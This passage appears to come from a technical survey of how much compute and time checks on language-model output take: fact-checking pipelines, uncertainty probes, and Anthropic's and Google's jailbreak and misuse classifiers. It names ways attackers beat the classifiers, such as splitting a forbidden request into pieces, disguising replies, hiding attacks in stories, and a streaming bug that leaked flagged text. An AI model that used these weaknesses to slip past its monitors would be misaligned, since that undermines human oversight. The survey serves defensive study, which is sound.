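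Other systems reduce the number of passes by handling many claims together. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) builds on VeriScore, a checker that runs one search per claim and skips opinions and advice. For an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 calls to extract claims, 23 searches and 23 calls for verdicts. These 60 calls and searches take about 100 seconds. VeriFastScore uses each sentence as a search query and gives all the results to one model with 8 billion parameters, which lists and labels the claims in a single call.

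This made the check 6.6 times as fast, so it takes about 15 seconds. The single call is still long because the model has to write out every claim, and the list averages about 330 tokens, nearly as many as the answers being checked. The faster check's overall scores for individual answers had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. It agreed less closely on single claims, giving 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label and 18% a different one, and missing 15%. That may be good enough for ranking models, where errors average out, but they don't average out when a check has to correct a particular sentence.

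EAVer, a system from Zheng and colleagues, uses a model with 8 billion parameters. The model groups claims about the same person or event and rates its confidence in each claim. It runs searches only for groups that contain a doubtful claim. After a search, it writes a short memo of the evidence, which it can use for later claims. Each answer needed about three searches. Zheng and colleagues compared EAVer with older checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a benchmark labeled by human annotators. The search-based pipelines ran on GPT-4.1, except VeriFastScore, which has its own trained model.

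| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 61.5% | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |

SAFE made more than a hundred searches per answer, but it scored lower than GPT-4.1 on its own in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. The comparison probably understates the older pipelines' accuracy, because it scores only claims worded like those on the annotators' list, and the pipelines often split or rephrase claims differently. On a second benchmark, SAFE and FIRE score within 0.01 points of each other on all three measures, which looks more like an error in the table than a coincidence.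 Even the best checker here accepts more than a third of unsupported claims, so none of them can certify an answer as correct.

Fact-checking systems now usually try to search less. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact also judges the claims it is confident about without searching for them. It uses some of the compute this saves to read longer passages from the documents it finds, because search-result snippets often leave out the relevant sentence.

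Recent systems with published timings still take several seconds per claim. *CAAFC* (2026) describes a checker that uses a 27-billion-parameter model and takes 6 seconds. It spends 1.5 seconds extracting the claim, 1.5 judging it, and presumably the other 3 finding evidence. GPT-5.2 with a plain fact-checking prompt took 3.5 seconds and scored almost the same on a benchmark of dialogues, 0.682 against 0.684. *Verify as You Go* (2026) presents a browser extension that takes 8 to 17 seconds per claim. Controversial claims take longest because they need repeated searches. The extension runs in the background while people read, so the delay matters less.

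The price of checking a claim hasn't fallen much either, at least for harder material. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) reports 1.3 cents for GPT-5.1 to check a claim about an image, plus 0.3 cents for an image search. Each claim took about 11,000 input tokens, most of them presumably evidence. Those prices are for OpenAI's batch service, which is meant for work that doesn't need an immediate response.

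### Smaller models for the verdict

Deciding whether a given piece of evidence supports a claim is a narrow task that a small model can learn. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained models to score whether a document supports a sentence. The best of them has 770 million parameters.

The small model was trained on documents written by GPT-4 in which a fact follows only from two sentences read together. GPT-4 also wrote versions with one of the two sentences missing, so the fact no longer follows. Training on both versions taught the small model to check for every piece of support instead of matching keywords.

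On ten benchmarks, MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. The 13,000 checks cost $0.24 in rented hardware with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls. At those rates, the calls would cost $1.07 to $1.69 with GPT-4 and less than half a cent with MiniCheck.

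The saving is smaller today because general models have become cheap. GPT-6 Luna would run 13,000 checks of 1,000 input tokens each for about $1.30, about five times MiniCheck's cost. But an operator can run a small specialized model on its own hardware, without sending data elsewhere. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a checker built to run on consumer hardware. It looks for the passages that most strongly support and most strongly contradict each claim, and flags the whole answer if it finds a single confident contradiction. It beat other methods of similar size on three of four benchmarks, but its developers don't claim that it matches the large commercial models.

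*MiniCheck* also reports that splitting each sentence into smaller facts before checking it doubled GPT-4's cost to $212 and raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points, while the MiniCheck model's accuracy fell by 1.4 points. An operator who already has the evidence can therefore check whole sentences and cut the number of calls by a factor of two to four. Splitting may still help with finding evidence.

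Making the judging of claims cheaper saves little when the check also has to search. In SAFE's run with GPT-4o-mini, all model calls together accounted for 13% of the cost, so even free calls would have saved only that much. Small checkers help most when the application already has the documents, as when a model summarizes a report or answers from a company's manuals, because the check then needs no search and can run on every sentence.

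### Answering again and measuring disagreement

Resampling needs no documents. If a model has learned a fact, it should give the same answer each time, and if it is guessing, its answers should vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe asking a model for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. They call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are wrong and arbitrary.

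Comparing the words of the answers doesn't work, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. The system samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where the sum runs over the groups and P(c) is the probability of an answer in group c. When the model's word probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group serves as P(c), and Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well. If all ten samples agree, the entropy is 0. If they split five and five, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

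With ten samples per question, semantic entropy ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, averaged across 30 combinations of models and question sets. This percentage is called AUROC or AUC, and random guessing would score 50%. Entropy calculated from the wording scored 69%, as did a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

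The check requires the model to write ten answers besides the original, and a second model to decide which of the ten mean the same thing. The second model compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions, which takes 18 calls if all ten agree and can take 90 if they all differ. The calls are short, and a small model can handle them.

Resampling has a latency advantage over searching because the samples depend only on the question. The system can start generating them alongside the answer, whereas a search for evidence has to wait until there is a claim to check. If there is enough spare hardware, the check adds little time beyond grouping the samples at the end. The user still can't see any text until the samples are complete, unless the operator is willing to show it unchecked.

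Resampling generates little extra text when answers are one sentence long. The answers in the main experiment averaged 96 characters, or roughly 25 to 30 tokens, so ten samples have fewer tokens than one long answer. Resampling a 500-token answer ten times would take 5,000 tokens, which would cost 25 cents at Astra's prices. It also wouldn't work well, because two long answers can mention different facts without contradicting each other.

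For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answers each question three more times, and the method computes entropy over those answers and the claim itself. This is close to Chain-of-Verification with each question repeated. For an answer with 23 claims and one question per claim, the method takes one pass to split the text, 23 to write the questions and 69 to answer them, or 93 before any passes to group the answers by meaning. That is more than VeriScore's 60 passes, but it needs no searches. In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of little-known people, the method beat asking the model directly whether each claim was true.

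The grouping step also makes mistakes. When a model was asked when a television service launched, it answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The system counted these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer.

### Reading the disagreement from inside the model

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations, which avoids generating ten extra answers to measure uncertainty. They ran the ten-sample procedure on a set of training questions, labeled each question as high or low in entropy, and fitted the probe to those labels, so they needed no human judgments of which answers were correct. In use, the probe takes one set of activations from one answer, so its compute overhead is close to zero, while resampling adds five to ten times the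 compute of the original answer.

The probes caught fewer errors than full sampling did, but on new kinds of question they outperformed probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. For models with 7 billion parameters, their AUROC was 8 to 11 points higher. An experiment with added context suggests that the probes measure uncertainty. Giving Llama-2-7B a passage that contained the answer raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its measured entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it hadn't been trained with such passages.

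A probe can also read the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and a system can use the result to decide whether to answer at once, search first or pass the question on. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that answers directly when the probe indicates high confidence and otherwise sends the question to stronger models. The probe adds less than 0.1% to the compute and runs in parallel with generation. It had the best AUROC in 10 of 12 comparisons with earlier methods.

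A similar method can judge a claim that somebody else wrote. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) runs a model once on each claim and uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the claim is true. On a single A100 accelerator, a model with 8 billion parameters took 0.06 seconds per claim, about a hundredth of the time the checker in *CAAFC* needs. Checking 21 claims in a row would take 1.3 seconds, but a separate step has to extract the claims from the answer first.

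Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, avoid the extraction step by scoring every token as the model writes it. Their probes target invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, which occupy specific places in the text. To train the probes, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the entities in long answers as supported or not. The probes need no searches after training. The researchers tested a plain linear probe and one with small adapters, which are extra weights that slightly change the model.

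| Method, on Llama-3.3-70B | AUC, long answers | Invented entities caught, long answers | Wrong answers caught, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 86% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 95% |

The last two columns use a false positive rate of 10%. The probes do much better than semantic entropy on long answers and need no extra samples. The quality of the training labels limits the probes' accuracy. In a test with planted errors, the labeling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

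A false positive rate of 10% is high for text full of names and dates. If an answer contains 20 correct entities and the probe's errors are independent, the probe flags at least one entity in 88% of such answers. Obeso and colleagues also tried having the model stop and decline to answer whenever a score crossed a threshold. To reduce hallucinations meaningfully, they had to give up about half of the correct answers, and they consider the probes too unreliable for production.

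The same probe is more useful for deciding what to search for. If 5 of every 100 entities in a model's answers are invented, the probe with adapters flags about 3.6 of those 5 and 9.5 of the 95 real ones. Searching only for flagged entities cuts the number of searches by 87% but misses 28% of the invented ones. An answer with 20 entities would need two or three searches. The interface could show the text immediately and mark the flagged entities until the results arrive. Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers use probes in a similar way, as the first stage of a cascade.

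### Errors the model repeats

Resampling and the probes that imitate it depend on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. If the training data contained a common misconception, all ten samples may repeat it, giving an entropy of 0. A probe trained to predict entropy would then correctly give a low score, even though the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and restrict their method to arbitrary errors.

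Errors that a model repeats across samples may make up a growing share of its remaining errors as models get larger. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that errors that varied across samples became much rarer as models grew, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose. All four types of detector in the study had trouble with the repeated errors. Adding a probe on a second model's activations helped considerably, because different models often repeat different errors. This requires a forward pass for the second model to read the answer, but no search.

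The probes of Obeso and colleagues are a partial exception, because their labels came from the web, not from the model's own disagreement. They can learn that some kinds of detail, such as obscure case citations, are often invented. They also work on text from other models, losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC, so they don't depend entirely on one model's uncertainty. But they often miss false relations between real things, such as a real scientist paired with the wrong university, because neither name is invented. And no probe can detect that a company changed its chief executive after the model's training ended if nothing in the prompt mentions it.

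A search can find all of these errors if the system runs one and the model interprets the results correctly. FIRE and EAVer save most of their searches by skipping claims that the model rates as certain, but repeated errors are most likely among those claims. In EAVer, 15% of the verdicts on high-confidence claims were wrong. When Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence rule, searches rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer, and the system still accepted 36% of unsupported claims. Part of the problem is that the model can misread the evidence. For the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922, a search returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and a model can easily take the wrong year from them.

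To find out how many confident errors get through, an operator has to check some claims by searching even when the model appears certain. A full SAFE check of a 21-claim answer costs about 13 cents with the smaller model. Running it after the fact on one answer in a hundred adds an average of 0.13 cents per answer, or about 5% of Astra's price for writing one.

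## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers: from 24% extra compute to about 1%

A check that stops a model from helping someone make a chemical weapon has to run on every conversation, whereas a fact-check that takes more compute than the answer can still run on a small sample of traffic. The weapons check also has to block harmful instructions before the user reads them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published how much compute four designs for such a check use. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers.

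The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The main concern is universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question helps an attacker much less.

### Two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the reply

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original design, in which one guard model reads the user's prompt and another reads Claude's reply. The guard models are trained using a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generates training examples for each entry, and further steps translate and paraphrase them and add known jailbreaks.

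After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, based on the text so far. The system stops the reply if the score crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read the text as Claude writes it.

Anthropic first tested a prototype with classifiers as large as the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it. No submission got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have deployed it.

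To make the design practical, the researchers expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and switched to classifiers based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the new version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It added an estimated 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19.

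The refusal rate depends heavily on which topics are forbidden. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to the prototype's broader constitution, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. Both of its classifiers helped block attacks. On a sample of prompts from the human testing, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against safety training alone, 2% with a prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both.

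### Reading each reply with its prompt

Further testing found two kinds of attack that still worked. One split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model reassemble it. The other had the model disguise its reply so that a classifier that checked only the reply would not flag it.

Such tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one trick and 49% under another. The difference suggests that attackers could find tricks that reduce the model's capability less.

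*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced both guard models with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates each reply together with its prompt. The classifier checks the prompt first, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as Claude writes it. Because of caching, it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every batch.

Reading replies in context increased the compute needed for checking by 50%. The older system used a small internal model for replies, while the exchange classifier uses a Haiku-sized model for everything. In human testing, the rate of serious failures fell by about half.

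### The two-stage cascade

To reduce the extra compute, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier reads every exchange, using about a third as much compute as the large one would. It passes about 10% of exchanges to the large classifier, which is based on Claude Haiku 4.5. A flag from the small classifier only triggers this second check, so Anthropic could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

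If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade formula gives

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433

The small classifier contributes 0.333 to this total, or 77%, which matches the share Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. By this calculation, running the larger classifier on everything uses 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade.

The reported reduction in compute from the original exchange classifier is larger, at 5.4 times, but most of it came from other changes. Updating the larger classifier and making the serving software more efficient had already cut compute by a factor of 3. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, which is somewhat less than the calculated 2.3, and rounding in the published inputs may explain part of the difference. An operator who adopts only the cascade should expect it to cut compute by a factor of about two.

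Even if the small classifier had escalated nothing, the cascade would still have used 77% as much compute, so any larger saving had to come from reducing the compute used by the small classifier itself.

### A probe that reads every layer

The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's own activations. At each token t, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

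z = w·ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations from all of the model's layers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The result z is called a logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability that the exchange is harmful, and a logit of 3 to about 95%.

The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, that is about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many. Using all the layers adds almost no compute and gave the best results, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding in a test on stored jailbreaks.

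Because a single odd token can produce a high logit in harmless text, the researchers average the logits over the last 16 tokens during training. In deployment they use an exponential moving average, which blends each new logit into a running value, so the server stores only one number between tokens. Averaging over many more tokens made the probe less accurate.

Training a probe for streamed text is also difficult because each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. A standard training loss penalizes the probe at every token where its score differs from the label, which pushes its scores for the shared paragraph toward 50%. These inflated scores could lead a streaming system to cut off harmless replies.

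Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this by giving each token's loss a weight that depends on its smoothed logit z̄:

weight of token t = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The sum is over all tokens s in the exchange. The setting τ controls how much the highest scores dominate, and the researchers used τ = 1.

Suppose a harmful reply opens with 100 tokens that have logits of −3, followed by 10 tokens with logits of 3. With equal weights, the opening would account for 91% of the total weight in the loss. With the new weights it accounts for 2.4%, so the loss barely penalizes the probe for rating the opening harmless.

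In a harmless reply, the same formula concentrates the penalty on false alarms. If one token out of 110 has a smoothed logit of 3 and the rest have −3, that token gets 79% of the weight. This suits streaming, where one confident mistake is enough to stop a reply. The new loss gave better results on the probe than the method Sharma and colleagues had used for their output classifier, which was trained on the highest score so far in each reply.

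### Combining the probe with a classifier

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. It missed fewer attacks than the small classifier it replaced and almost matched the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. But it also flagged more harmless scientific questions, which would be a serious drawback if it could refuse requests by itself.

In production, a high probe score only sends the exchange to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both logits:

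final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, or slightly below even odds. The classifier's score can therefore outweigh a positive probe score, but only if it is well below zero.

Combining the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's improves the decision because the two make different mistakes. On the attack data, the Haiku classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. The panels of similar checkers in the retry loops lacked this independence. The exact weights matter little, since equal weights were close to the best.

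Anthropic ran the system for a month in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring real exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second check, which cleared more than 99% of them. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, which would have ended in refusals in a live deployment.

### What "40 times cheaper" refers to

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the four systems as follows. "Last generation" is their own version of the design with separate prompt and reply classifiers.

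| System | Compute relative to last generation | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The production system's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive system in the table. The saving is about 29-fold over the previous generation and 8-fold over the two-stage cascade. The paper also reports a 100-fold saving over running the Haiku classifier on every exchange, but that figure comes from a fixed test set. In real traffic, 5.5% of exchanges are escalated, which limits that saving to about 18-fold unless the escalated exchanges are shorter than average.

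The eightfold compute saving over the cascade follows from the figures above. Removing the small classifier cuts the cascade's 27.8% by 77%, to 6.4%. Escalating 5.5% of exchanges instead of 10% then reduces it to 3.5%. The lighter first stage therefore reduces compute by a factor of more than 4, and the lower escalation rate by a factor of less than 2.

The change in refusal rate also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Refusals fell 32% compared with the last generation in the table, which had a rate of 0.073%, but rose 39% compared with the two-stage cascade. These rates come from different periods and partly from different Claude models, so small differences may not be due to the classifiers.

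The summary also puts the extra compute at about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is plausible, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. But the 23.7% was relative to the compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus 4. The same classifier adds a larger percentage to a smaller model's compute, so an operator guarding a small model would see an overhead above 1%.

### What the human testing can establish

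Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each system. It counted a serious failure when an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The last column below gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the counts assuming that failures are independent.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts, 95% interval |
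|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap. The production system has the lowest failure rate, but a second failure would have doubled that rate and made it the worst of the three newer designs instead of the best. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the last generation, there would still be about a 15% chance of it having at most one of the two systems' 14 combined failures.

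Pooling the three newer designs gives somewhat stronger evidence. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. If the systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 4% of the time, so reading replies with their prompts probably helped. There is almost no evidence on whether the production system is harder to break than the two-stage cascade.

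Even these calculations overstate how much can be learned from the counts. Testers send many related attempts while developing one attack, so the attempts aren't independent. The systems also guarded different Claude models. Before testing the two-stage cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards to favor universal attacks.

The bounty program also didn't include every capable attacker. No participant found a single attack that got past the two-stage cascade and drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but this is only moderately reassuring because the program missed the cascade's universal jailbreaks.

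A software error can also let text reach users after a classifier has flagged it. During human testing of the first prototype, one such error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. One submission looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to that error. Streaming systems are especially prone to such bugs because the server has to cut off a reply it has already started sending.

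### Reusing more of the model than a probe does

Before building the production system, Anthropic compared several ways of reusing Claude's computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors for prompts about biological weapons. The compute figures below are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' exact architecture secret.

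| Detector | Extra compute | Separate classifier with similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | between 2% and 9% extra compute |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | between 2% and 9% extra compute |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | about 25% extra compute |

The most accurate of these detectors reuses the main model's computation up to the last layer, then runs a retrained copy of that layer. To get a verdict, the system adds a question about whether the prompt is harmful, which gives the main model extra tokens to process and can delay the reply. A plain probe doesn't need the added question.

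The researchers also used the detectors as the first stage of a cascade, which escalated some prompts to a classifier as large as the guarded model. If total overhead is limited to 5%, the plain probe uses 0.1%, so the system can escalate 4.9% of prompts. The retrained layer uses 4.25%, so the system can escalate only 0.75%. This is why the probe did better on tight compute budgets, even though it was less accurate.

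Neither detector faced attackers trying to fool it, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do worse under direct attack because they are part of the model being attacked. Anthropic later argued that probes are harder to fool, because manipulating a model's internal activations is harder than manipulating its output. The human testing of the production system is consistent with Anthropic's argument, but it doesn't show how much the probe contributed and how much the classifier did.

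### Long prompts and Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and has deployed such probes in Gemini, its main language model. Its researchers had trouble with prompts of up to a million tokens, such as a request with several whole code repositories attached. Training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares probes trained only on short prompts and tested on long ones.

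| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention in 10-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

When a probe averages over the whole prompt, a short harmful request barely changes the result. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the highest moving average instead, which finds the request but also gives harmless text hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. The design Google selected processes each token's activations with a small neural network, then calculates a weighted average in every 10-token window and uses the highest average.

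Google's cascade has two thresholds. The probe alone clears prompts with low scores and flags those with very high scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model, checks only the prompts in between. In Anthropic's production system, by contrast, every exchange that the probe marks as suspicious goes to the classifier.

Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than sending all of them. The researchers also report a cascade that beats Flash with about a fiftieth of the compute. Judging 8% of average-length prompts would take about a twelfth, so that cascade must send Flash fewer or shorter prompts. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the saving in compute is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

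The probes are still easy to evade. When another model hid attacks inside stories, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. These probes also screen only prompts, so if they miss an attack there, they can't detect the harm in the reply.

### What a probe costs on a working server

A probe adds very few operations, but the server also has to move activations to it and wait for its score. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this overhead in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, using a probe built by Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and monitors Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. The server released each token only after the probe had scored it.

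With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of Beam's four accelerators, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Few chat users would notice the extra 97 milliseconds, but it is a large part of the usual gap between turns in spoken English.

Moving the probe to a fifth accelerator reduced the loss of output to 0.6%. If that accelerator did nothing else, output per accelerator would fall by about 20%, so sharing accelerators is probably cheaper for most operators.

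Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report how much compute Anthropic's system uses but not its latency. The system's probe sends 5.5% of exchanges to a second model. If the reply pauses during that check, the delay raises both p95 and p99 latency.

Reflection's probe was also accurate for its size. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a guard, detected 72.7%. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, though Kimi K3 judged whole sessions and the probe judged every token. For isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other general models were more accurate than the probe at low false positive rates. These results support using a language model for the second check, as Anthropic and Google do.

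Activations may contain little information that a second reading of the text couldn't recover. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained some monitors on a model's original computations and others on the same model's computations when it reprocessed a slightly altered transcript. The original computations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The monitors had to detect when a user's hint or a hidden instruction had changed the model's answer, so the result may not apply to weapons. But it suggests that a probe's main benefit is avoiding a second pass over the text.

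Probes also need maintenance. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how one version of a model represents information. A developer who updates the model has to test the probe again and may have to retrain it. A separate guard model reads text, so developers can more easily keep using it after an update.

### Handing a request to a weaker model

Anthropic has since made false alarms less disruptive for users. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, lists blocking classifiers for chemical and biological weapons among the safeguards on all its recent frontier models. Fable 5 added classifiers for cybersecurity, broader topics in biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building competing frontier models.

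When a request triggers one of the new classifiers, a less capable model answers it. This was Claude Opus 4.8 at first, and Anthropic later switched to Claude Opus 5 for biology requests. At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That could be up to a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate of the production jailbreak classifiers, although a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers cover far more topics. Such a rate would be hard to accept if every flag meant a refusal, but with the fallback, a user whose harmless question triggers a classifier still gets an answer from a weaker model.

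## Checks that must finish in under half a second: Airbnb listings, live video and streamed text

Anthropic set out to reduce the compute its jailbreak classifiers use, and it hasn't published how long they take. The developers of some products start with a deadline instead, and a check that misses it is useless to them, however accurate it is.

### Airbnb's 200 milliseconds

Airbnb uses a classifier to screen content for violations of its policy on pricing and payment transparency before users can publish it. Airbnb calls the classifier thousands of times a minute, and it must return each score within 200 milliseconds. A false positive stops a user from publishing legitimate content, so the classifier can't flag everything doubtful.

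In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha compare models for this job on 10,000 weighted examples. Their own candidate is Gemma4-E2B, an open model with 2 billion effective parameters that they fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples of the task. They score each model by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that break the policy) with recall (the share of violations that the model flags). A perfect classifier scores 1.

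Fine-tuning raised the small model's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902, while its median latency stayed at 35 milliseconds, with a p99 of about 85. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 900 milliseconds at the median and several seconds at p99, even on their low reasoning setting. GPT-6.1 Sol had an F1 of 0.88 (precision 0.82, recall 0.96). The large models are about as accurate as the small one, but a typical call takes more than four times as long as Airbnb allows. Letting them reason for longer didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

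Latency also affects how many calls run at once. At 3,000 calls a minute, a 35-millisecond classifier has fewer than two running at any moment, while a 900-millisecond one has 45.

Part of the small model's speed comes from never writing an answer. When a language model finishes reading a prompt that asks for "True" or "False", it has already calculated a probability for every token that could come next. The server can return those probabilities (usually as logarithms, called logprobs) and skip the writing. A common way to turn them into a score is

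score = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.24 and "False" 0.56, the score is 0.30. A written verdict would be "False" both for this score and for a score of 0.01. The score lets Airbnb choose its own threshold and raise it if the check blocks too many legitimate items. Most of the proprietary models in the comparison return only a verdict, so Airbnb can trade precision against recall only by rewriting the prompt. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, is an exception because it returns a probability. It was the most accurate model under 100 milliseconds that Airbnb hadn't trained itself.

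The comparison probably favors the fine-tuned model slightly. For models that return a score, Gibson and Elmalaha report the F1 at the best threshold on the test data, while a model that returns a verdict has no threshold to adjust. They found that other measures rank the models nearly identically, so this is unlikely to explain a large gap. The fine-tuned model was also trained on many examples of how Airbnb labels borderline cases, which the other models must infer from a prompt of about 400 words. With a prompt of 2,700 words, the proprietary models gained one to three points and roughly matched the fine-tuned model. The models fast enough to deploy gained little from the longer prompt.

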